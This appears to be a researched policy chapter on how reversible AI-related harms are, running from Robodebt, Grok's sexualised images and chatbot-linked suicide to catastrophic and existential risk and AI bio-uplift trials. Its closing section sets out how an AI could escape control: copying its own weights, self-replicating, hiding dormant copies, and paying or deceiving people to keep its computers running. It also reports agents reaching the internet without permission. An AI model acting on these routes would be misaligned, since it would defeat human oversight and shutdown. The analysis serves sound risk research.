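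The usual remedy for a wrongful decision is an appeal. People can't appeal effectively unless they know that a computer produced the decision and can find out how. Even a successful appeal may come too late to help.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits. It was a simple automated system that used no machine learning. The Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

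Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The program would average that over 26 fortnights and calculate that the student had an undeclared A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. The court said it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have irregular incomes.

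| What happened | Total | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government claimed false debts | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 | About A$4,070 |
| Government collected money, then refunded it or promised to | About A$751 million | About 381,000 | About A$1,970 |
| First settlement, paid in 2022 | A$112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 | Under A$285 |
| Second settlement, approved in June 2026 | A$475 million | About 125,000 | A$3,800 |

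*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, by Garbutt-Young, gives the number of claimants in the last row and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include about A$1 billion in false debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. The refunds and the two settlements together come to about A$1.3 billion.

The money has also been slow to arrive. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will start only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

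BBC's *Robodebt* reports that some people sold their cars or took out loans to pay debts they didn't owe. A refund with interest covers part of that loss. The law offered much less for distress, and the judge who approved the first settlement thought the negligence claims, which included distress, were weak. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. Felicity Button, who helped lead the class action, welcomed the second settlement but said others had suffered "irreparable damage", according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

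The government could have stopped the scheme much earlier. By July 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew of two suicides that the families blamed on the scheme, according to Osborne's account of the inquiry's report in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. Officials reviewed the individual cases but left the scheme running for over two more years. Tudge denies that he was indifferent. Australia still had courts that could hear a class action and voters who could change the government. The new government set up the inquiry in 2022, and evidence from it, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, led to the second settlement.

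Since then the corrections have been patchy. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that agencies publish their rules for experts to check, and that the government consider an auditing body. Three years later, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government had only just asked its Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions.

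In November 2025, the government made a new tool mandatory for deciding how much support older people receive. Human assessors collected the information but couldn't override the result, even when someone's health had worsened and the tool put them on a lower level of support. The health department has received 834 requests for an internal review.

Many people may not know that they have an automated decision to question. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four of 23 Australian agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

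### The Grok images

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, opened the image tools of its chatbot Grok to all users. People on Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. These counts suggest totals of about 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 of children. Because the sample included only 101 images of children, the second total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, and the AI-assisted sorting may have added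 further errors. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women alone.

The company could change Grok for everyone because it ran the model on its own servers. It limited image generation on X to paying users around 8 January and tightened the rules again on 14 January. In samples collected by the research group AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 per cent by mid-January. But AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) adds that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than X. In February, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people even when told those people had not consented, according to International Business Times UK's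 *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

None of these changes removed the pictures already made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January, and that anyone with the direct web address could open some images whose posts X had deleted. Sites also struggle to keep out images that have already been flagged. Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026) describes a New York Times search that found more than 75 previously flagged abuse images posted on X between January and June. These weren't necessarily made with Grok.

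The main US remedy is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. The act immediately criminalized publishing certain intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, so the removal duty took effect four months after the flood of Grok images. They must now remove an image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer regulator. Platforms that fail to comply face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

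Many of the Grok pictures may fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers nudity and sexual content. Grok put many of its victims in bikinis, and an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not qualify, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). A cropped copy may also fall outside the Act because it isn't identical to the original. Software can recognise slightly altered pictures, and the FTC's chairman asked platforms to consider using such tools to block repeat uploads, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, but the Act does not require this.

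The 48-hour removal deadline starts when the victim complains, which may be long after the image appeared. Suppose people repost each copy of an image once every two days on average. The image will die out only if copies last less than two days on average. If the victim takes five days to find a copy and the platform takes two more to remove it, each copy produces three or four others first. Blocking known images at upload would help much more than a shorter deadline, but no platform can remove a copy from someone's own computer.

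Victims and governments have also gone to court. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company over sexualised images of her. It denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious pictures can't breach anyone's privacy. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. The company says it tightened its protections promptly. Such penalties may deter other companies, but they normally go to the state, not to the people in the pictures.

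Oregon also alleges that more than 90 per cent of xAI's reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation initially lacked basic information that police needed, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. If that is true, police had little chance of using those reports to find a child in danger.

Governments can still try different rules. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block the ban. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns such apps but argues that the law is far too broad. If a court agrees, Minnesota can pass a narrower law. An EU ban took effect in December, although in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) suggests that enforcing older rules might have helped. X already had to assess the risks of its services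 each year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the product had drawn her son into an emotionally dependent and sexualised relationship and had failed to get him help.

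The same week, the company announced that it would show a suicide-prevention line to users who mentioned self-harm. In December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. That November, 21 months after Setzer's death, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

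The later changes came too late for Garcia, but they may protect other teenagers if the company can tell how old they are. There was no trial, so no court decided how much the chatbot contributed to her son's death. That is hard to establish because suicide usually has several causes. A private settlement spares a family years of litigation, but other developers learn less from it than from published findings.

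### Lost work and lower pay

Employers can reverse a decision to automate more easily than workers can recover from it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered. Rehiring doesn't make up the lost earnings of someone who took worse-paid work in the meantime.

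Earnings losses from losing a job can last for years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) tracked long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs at shrinking firms. Several years later, they were still earning about 25 per cent less than expected. For someone who had earned $50,000, that is $12,500 a year, so six months' severance pay would cover only two years of the loss. These workers lost their jobs in a bad regional economy long before modern AI, so the figure shows how large such losses can be but doesn't predict the losses AI will cause. Retraining and wage insurance, which pays part of the gap between an old and a new wage, can reduce the loss if governments offer them early.

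### Orders to delete a model

A company can delete someone's photograph from its database, but a model trained on the photograph keeps whatever it learned. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the photograph, which can be very expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper methods that adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to check that these remove all of the photograph's influence.

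In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had used face recognition on many users without proper consent and had kept photographs from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs, along with the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. A 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica had also required the deletion of algorithms, but the Everalbum settlement became the usual template for later AI cases.

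In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete data it had collected from children through a diet app without their parents' permission, along with the algorithms built from that data. In 2023 it applied the same remedy to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies that held them to do the same. According to the complaint, staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Deletion protects later customers and takes away something the company gained by breaking the law, but it can't undo that search.

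This remedy works only while the regulator knows who holds the model, so it largely fails once strangers have downloaded the weights. A new model trained on the old one's answers may also keep much of what the old one learned.

### Learning at other people's expense

In each of these cases, people could still change the product or the law afterwards. This makes local experiments reasonable for most present harms. If Australia had first tried income averaging on 2,000 people and checked the results, it could have discovered the false debts, refunded them and dropped the idea. Some people would still have suffered real losses, but far fewer.

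Small trials are much worse at detecting rare deaths. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, and a city gives 20,000 of them a chatbot that raises the risk by half. The city should expect three deaths a year instead of two. But even if the chatbot were harmless, chance would produce three or more deaths about one year in three. With ten million users, the increase from 1,000 deaths to 1,500 would be unmistakable, but the chatbot would already have caused 500 deaths.

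Investigators can learn sooner by reading what the chatbot wrote in individual cases. These records are more detailed than anything a doctor has after a suspected drug reaction. Many users are also at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Even a small change in ChatGPT's replies could matter to many of them, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them.

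Medicine and aviation also learn from deaths, but under rules that make this easier to defend. An ethics committee reviews the plan for a drug trial before it starts, and participants must normally give informed consent. In the United States, when the sponsor learns of an unexpected death that the drug may have caused, it must report the death within seven days. Air-accident investigators publish their findings so that other airlines can act on them. On most international flights, an airline must pay proven losses from a passenger's death in an accident, up to roughly $200,000, even if it was not at fault.

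People affected by AI often have none of this protection. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. She notes that medicine adopted its safeguards after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. The women whose photographs Grok altered may never have used it, and Robodebt's victims could not decline to take part. Outsiders cannot easily investigate, either. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) notes that governments mostly know only what companies choose to tell them about advanced models.

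Taylor's objection to experiments on these terms is strong, but it doesn't apply to every experiment. Medicine falls short of its own ideal too, since US rules do not generally require sponsors to compensate people injured in trials. A city testing an automated benefits system could ask for volunteers, keep paying the old benefit while a dispute is open, and set aside money in advance to cover mistakes. Consent is harder to get for technologies that affect bystanders, such as image generators, so developers should have to test them more before anyone uses them.

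Small harms are easier to miss. If a faulty program underpays 200,000 people by $15 a month, hardly anyone will spend a day on an appeal, yet together they lose $36 million a year. Errors can also repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose 20 employers each wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, practically no qualified person who applies to all 20 will be rejected everywhere. But if they all use the same screening model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all 20 will reject the same one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to track applicants across employers to find the people the model shut out.

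## Catastrophes a civilisation could recover from, and those it could not

The Robodebt scheme ruined some families, but it did not harm the courts that heard their case or the taxpayers who funded the settlements. A large enough disaster would also destroy the institutions that help victims recover.

A global catastrophe does harm worldwide, but civilisation may still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines existential catastrophe in much this way, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition specifies a death toll. A war that killed seven billion people would be a global catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, and an existential one if they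 never could.

Physical destruction could be existential if it killed everyone or caused what Bostrom calls an unrecovered collapse, in which survivors never regain most of today's economic and technological abilities. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild, even after a nuclear war, so he thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. Separately, people could survive in good health but permanently lose their freedom or control over their future.

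### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

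The first war would kill 7.92 billion of the eight billion people now alive. The second would also kill the remaining 80 million and prevent all later lives. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is 10^16 later lives, assuming a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years. That is more than a million times the number killed in the first war. On these figures, even a one-in-a-million chance that the first war's survivors would die out matters more than all the deaths in that war.

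This argument depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss. Someone who thinks that not being born harms nobody would count only people already alive, and would find the first step 99 times as bad as the second. Bostrom assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs, but he points out that other moral views also condemn extinction. Extinction would end science, art and other projects that people have carried on for generations.

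A government can justify strict prevention without settling this dispute. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that kills a tenth of Americans amounts to an average of about 34,000 deaths a year. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so removing a tenth of this risk would be worth at least $34 billion a year, without counting foreigners or future generations. Whether the pandemic might also become existential affects how much more the government should spend, and which disaster it should prevent first if it can't afford to prevent them all.

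### What survivors would need

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in about five years from 1347. England's population took roughly three centuries to return to its earlier level, partly because plague kept coming back. English society recovered long before then, since Parliament, the courts and the universities continued and surviving labourers earned higher wages.

It helped the survivors that plague doesn't damage fields, tools or buildings, and that most of them already knew how to farm. Luisa Rodriguez, who researches global catastrophes, asked whether people today could survive a collapse in which nearly all the world's industrial food, water and power systems, along with its governments, stopped working for more than six months. She considered three cases.

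| Share of people killed | Other damage | Survivors at first | Rodriguez's view of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No major damage | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks the chance of extinction passes 50% only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth if they found each other.

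Food is the most urgent need. In the first case, Rodriguez expects stored food and supplies to last a reduced population for one to ten years. In that time, survivors could learn to farm, hunt and fish. Several tens of millions could then support themselves indefinitely, so even her mildest case allows for billions of further deaths if civilisation collapses.

Survivors would also need local knowledge. More than 100 men of the British Franklin expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s, although the Inuit had lived there for centuries. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. They would be much better prepared than people in cities, provided they could still reach their land and get seed.

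Her main argument for survival is that the survivors would be scattered. Eight million survivors might form 800 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, that chance would be 45 per cent.

Rodriguez acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume each group survives or dies independently of the others. A drought in one valley doesn't affect groups in the next, but an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would search for the remaining groups. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a further disaster that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are.

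The evidence is also thin. Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She researched her section on surviving without food, water and power systems for five to ten hours, using popular books, newspaper articles and expert interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject. There are a few other works, such as Haydn Belfield's chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in a book on the history of collapse (listed in P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse*).

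### Help, fuel and a second disaster

Humanity could survive a collapse more easily than it could rebuild afterwards. Roman writes in *Theories and Models* that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid, significant loss of social and political complexity. Rodriguez's estimates concern extinction, and she leaves open whether the survivors would ever restore that complexity.

Many societies have recovered from disasters, but most had outside help. Hiroshima regained about its pre-bomb population by the late 1950s, but the rest of Japan supplied food, materials and new residents. After a worldwide disaster, there might be no undamaged region to send help. The Black Death is a better comparison because it struck most of Europe and the Middle East within a few years, though it doesn't show how a society that depends on supermarkets and power grids would cope.

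Outsiders can also make a catastrophe worse. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Spanish forces and their local allies took the Aztec capital the following year. Mexico's Indigenous population kept falling for most of a century, under rulers who had little interest in restoring the earlier society.

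Energy would be another difficulty. Britain's industrial revolution began with coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and most of that coal is now gone. Survivors might have to start again with poorer deposits, wood and water power. This would slow them down, but probably not stop them. Some Brazilian firms still use charcoal to make iron. Ruined cities would also contain huge amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, and melting down scrap takes much less energy than making metal from ore. But nobody has industrialised from ruins, so this is conjecture. Recovery also becomes less likely if civilisation collapses repeatedly, because each new industrial society would burn more of the remaining fuel.

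The longer rebuilding takes, the more likely another disaster is to interrupt it. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.5 per cent a year, survivors have a 61 per cent chance of getting through a 100-year recovery without one, and a 22 per cent chance if recovery takes 300 years. Rodriguez's estimates exclude second catastrophes, so they are too optimistic about the long run.

An interrupted recovery can start again. Bostrom argues that endless cycles of collapse would require an unusual cause that is strong enough to destroy each civilisation, too weak to kill everybody, and likely to return whenever people rebuild. A disease that persisted in animals might be such a cause. The weights of a dangerous AI model probably would not last as long, because hard drives usually fail within decades.

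### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Bostrom also imagined a discovery that would let many individuals cause enormous harm, with no effective defence. Engineered diseases may come closest to this, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI helps people make viruses.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment conducted between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the participants worked with a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen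 out dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group, which did not have AI (6.6 per cent). The trial found no evidence that AI helped, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

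Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they combined the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

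Biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, a much clearer effect than the study found. The results fell short partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials or genetic sequences, and apparently also because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

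Whether such results will last depends on which held participants back more, wrong advice or poor hand skills. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND found that the AI often gave wrong advice, so poor hand skills were not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Developers may correct the wrong advice in their next model, but poor hand skills will probably take longer to overcome, unless people learn to get more help from video and cameras.

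AI already makes a large difference in tasks that need no hands-on skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices who used language models to solve biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

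Making a weapon would take many more steps than either study tested. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing them all. But by the same arithmetic, if AI raised the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all seven would rise to about 8 per cent, more than ten times as high.

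Neither calculation is a forecast, because the steps are not independent. Someone who is careful at one step will probably be careful at the next. For all three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 1.3 times, roughly the same as for a single task. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be where an amateur fails. We also can't tell from the trial how much the better models of 2026 would help.

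### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published in June, treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic calls its conclusion about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. It reached the same conclusions about the two thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that the newer Mythos 5.1 had also reached only CB-1.

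These judgments are consistent with the laboratory trial. CB-1 concerns people with some training using newer models, and CB-2 concerns teams with far more skill and money than the trial's participants. Such a team may already have solved the practical problems that defeated the novices.

Outsiders have limited ways to check Anthropic's conclusions. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026. The earlier version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and notes that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May.

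Even a model above CB-2 would not carry out an attack by itself. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a weapons project, bought biological materials or released a disease.

### Power cuts and wrecked equipment

Attacks on infrastructure vary greatly in how long their effects last. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within about six hours, largely by sending staff to operate switches by hand. This was possible because the equipment that carried the power still worked and staff still knew how to run it without computers. A company without those skills would have taken longer.

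Replacing destroyed equipment is much slower. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to wreck a 27-ton generator, which showed that software can do permanent physical damage. Large power transformers can take two years or more to arrive because manufacturers build many of them to order. If the world's factories could make 1,000 a year and an attack destroyed 3,000, replacing them would take at least three years, and longer if the factories also lost power.

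A six-hour power cut is far from the worldwide failure that Rodriguez calls a civilisational collapse. Destroying thousands of transformers in many countries could come much closer, since hospitals, water pumps and food distribution depend on electricity. Spare transformers and rationing would help, and some regions would probably escape. AISI has measured how well models attack a simulated company network, but nobody has shown that AI could do physical damage across many countries at once.

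A severe pandemic could stop the same systems without physically damaging them, if too many of the people who run them died or stayed at home. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, thinks that losing half the population or less could cause a collapse because modern economies depend on so many connected systems. Rodriguez expects that four billion survivors could keep those systems working somewhere. Manheim's *Systemic Existential Risk* suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, perhaps unavoidably.

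Protecting essential workers would help in either case. RAND examined respirators, air cleaning and safe zones as defences against three imagined diseases: one that spreads fast, one that spreads before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists in the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. Unlike a vaccine, a good respirator protects against a disease that nobody has identified yet.

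### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who also described the work in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*). The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by finding one. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately altering the climate to make the Earth uninhabitable.

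RAND researchers concluded that AI could possibly cause human extinction, but that doing so would be extremely difficult. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone and that diseases were a greater threat. An AI system that killed everyone would also have to keep its own power stations and computers running afterwards. The Sociable reports that AI could still cause great devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

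The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with specific obstacles that people can examine. But it analyses scenarios, so it can't give a measured probability. Failing to find a conclusive threat is also weak evidence that no threat exists, especially when the attacker might be more inventive than the researchers.

Bostrom makes the related point that when an estimate of risk is very small, most of the risk can come from the chance that the estimate is wrong. An analysis might put the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the real risk in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possible mistake.

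The evidence for each link in these scenarios differs a great deal:

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| AI helps novices solve biology problems at a computer | Measured |
| AI helps novices finish virus-production tasks | Measured in one trial, with no clear effect |
| AI could help someone with basic training make a known weapon | Developer's judgment, based on tests |
| Software can destroy a generator | Demonstrated |
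| AI could destroy power equipment in many countries at once | Conjectured |
| Humanity would probably survive 99.99% mortality | Judged from history and rough calculations |
| Survivors would rebuild an industrial society | Conjectured |
| AI could cause extinction | Analysed in scenarios, neither shown nor ruled out |

### Learning without a first disaster

Even if Rodriguez is right that humanity could survive almost any of these disasters, that would not justify letting a regulator wait for one before correcting the rules. A disease that killed 1 per cent of the world's population would kill 80 million people, more than die from all causes in a normal year. Waiting to learn from such a disaster would be acceptable only if the lesson saved even more lives and could not be learned more safely. The victims also could not consent, and the country that allowed the risk could not keep the damage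 within its borders.

England's population took three centuries to recover. That is a short time in the history of a species, but the eventual recovery does not help the people who lose their families. A catastrophe can therefore be irreversible in practice even if civilisation eventually recovers.

People may not learn the right lesson from a disaster. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet scientists and governments still disagree about whether it began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Investigators might also struggle to find the source of an engineered disease. Homeland Security News Wire quotes a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI could help design biological agents that existing methods can't trace to their makers. A government that doesn't know how a disaster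 happened can't be confident that new rules would prevent another.

Researchers and companies can learn about these attacks in safer ways. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus to study some of the skills needed to make a dangerous one. Power companies can practise restoring electricity by hand, and engineers can destroy one generator in a laboratory to learn how to protect others. Governments can also act on single steps that an attacker can't easily avoid. In 2026, the United States introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which it can relax if they prove too strict. But nobody can safely rehearse a whole attack, so regulators will have to decide how much to restrict while some of the most important steps remain untested.

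## Permanent loss of human control and permanent concentration of power

Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become able to last indefinitely. It need not be cruel at first. People could keep the power stations running and the shops full, and still lose the ability to correct anything that went wrong afterwards.

Humans could permanently lose control of AI if systems kept running after people tried to stop them, and power could become permanently concentrated if a small group used AI to take and hold it. Either could also happen gradually, without a rebellion or a coup, if institutions stopped needing people's work and consent.

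### AI systems that copy themselves

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases an emergency plan on the difference between those two cases. The difference is less sharp for policy. If a shutdown would do so much damage that no government will order it, the loss of control is already irreversible in practice.

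To get out of its developer's reach, an AI system would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, get money for computers or steal access to them, install the copy there and keep it running while people looked for it. AISI tests these skills separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

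AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified settings and cautioned that success there does not mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. Real cloud companies check their customers and close suspicious accounts. The tests also measure whether a model can do the tasks when told to, not whether it would try without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, but they still ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off.

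A moderate success rate could still matter if a model can try repeatedly. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. In 20 attempts, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure would also give defenders a chance to notice, so the model might not get 20 attempts.

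### What would make shutdown impossible in practice

A single escaped copy of an AI on a rented server is a problem for the company that owns the server. Shutdown becomes much harder once there are many copies. If defenders find and delete 990 of 1,000 copies, and the number remaining doubles every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week.

The best reason to doubt that copies could multiply so fast is that they need resources. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an uncontrolled AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. To operate worldwide, the AI would need all five, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. People currently run the factories and repair the data centres, so an AI that drove everyone away would eventually run out of working chips. It might instead pay people to maintain its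 computers, or deceive them into doing so.

An advanced model uses expensive chips and a lot of electricity while it is running, and somebody may notice the bill. A dormant copy needs only storage space, and defenders could miss it for years, but it can do nothing until someone or something starts it. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralising the threat, which has to be finished before anyone switches the networks back on. Otherwise a hidden copy could restart the incident.

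Defenders also have to identify who or what is attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly blamed another country might retaliate against people whose help it needed.

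The last obstacle to switching off an AI is that people depend on it. ChatGPT users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o even though they stood to lose only a favourite chatbot. If a misbehaving AI scheduled a country's hospitals and balanced its power grid, officials who wanted to switch it off would have to accept foreseeable deaths without proof that they were preventing a disaster.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

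*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world.

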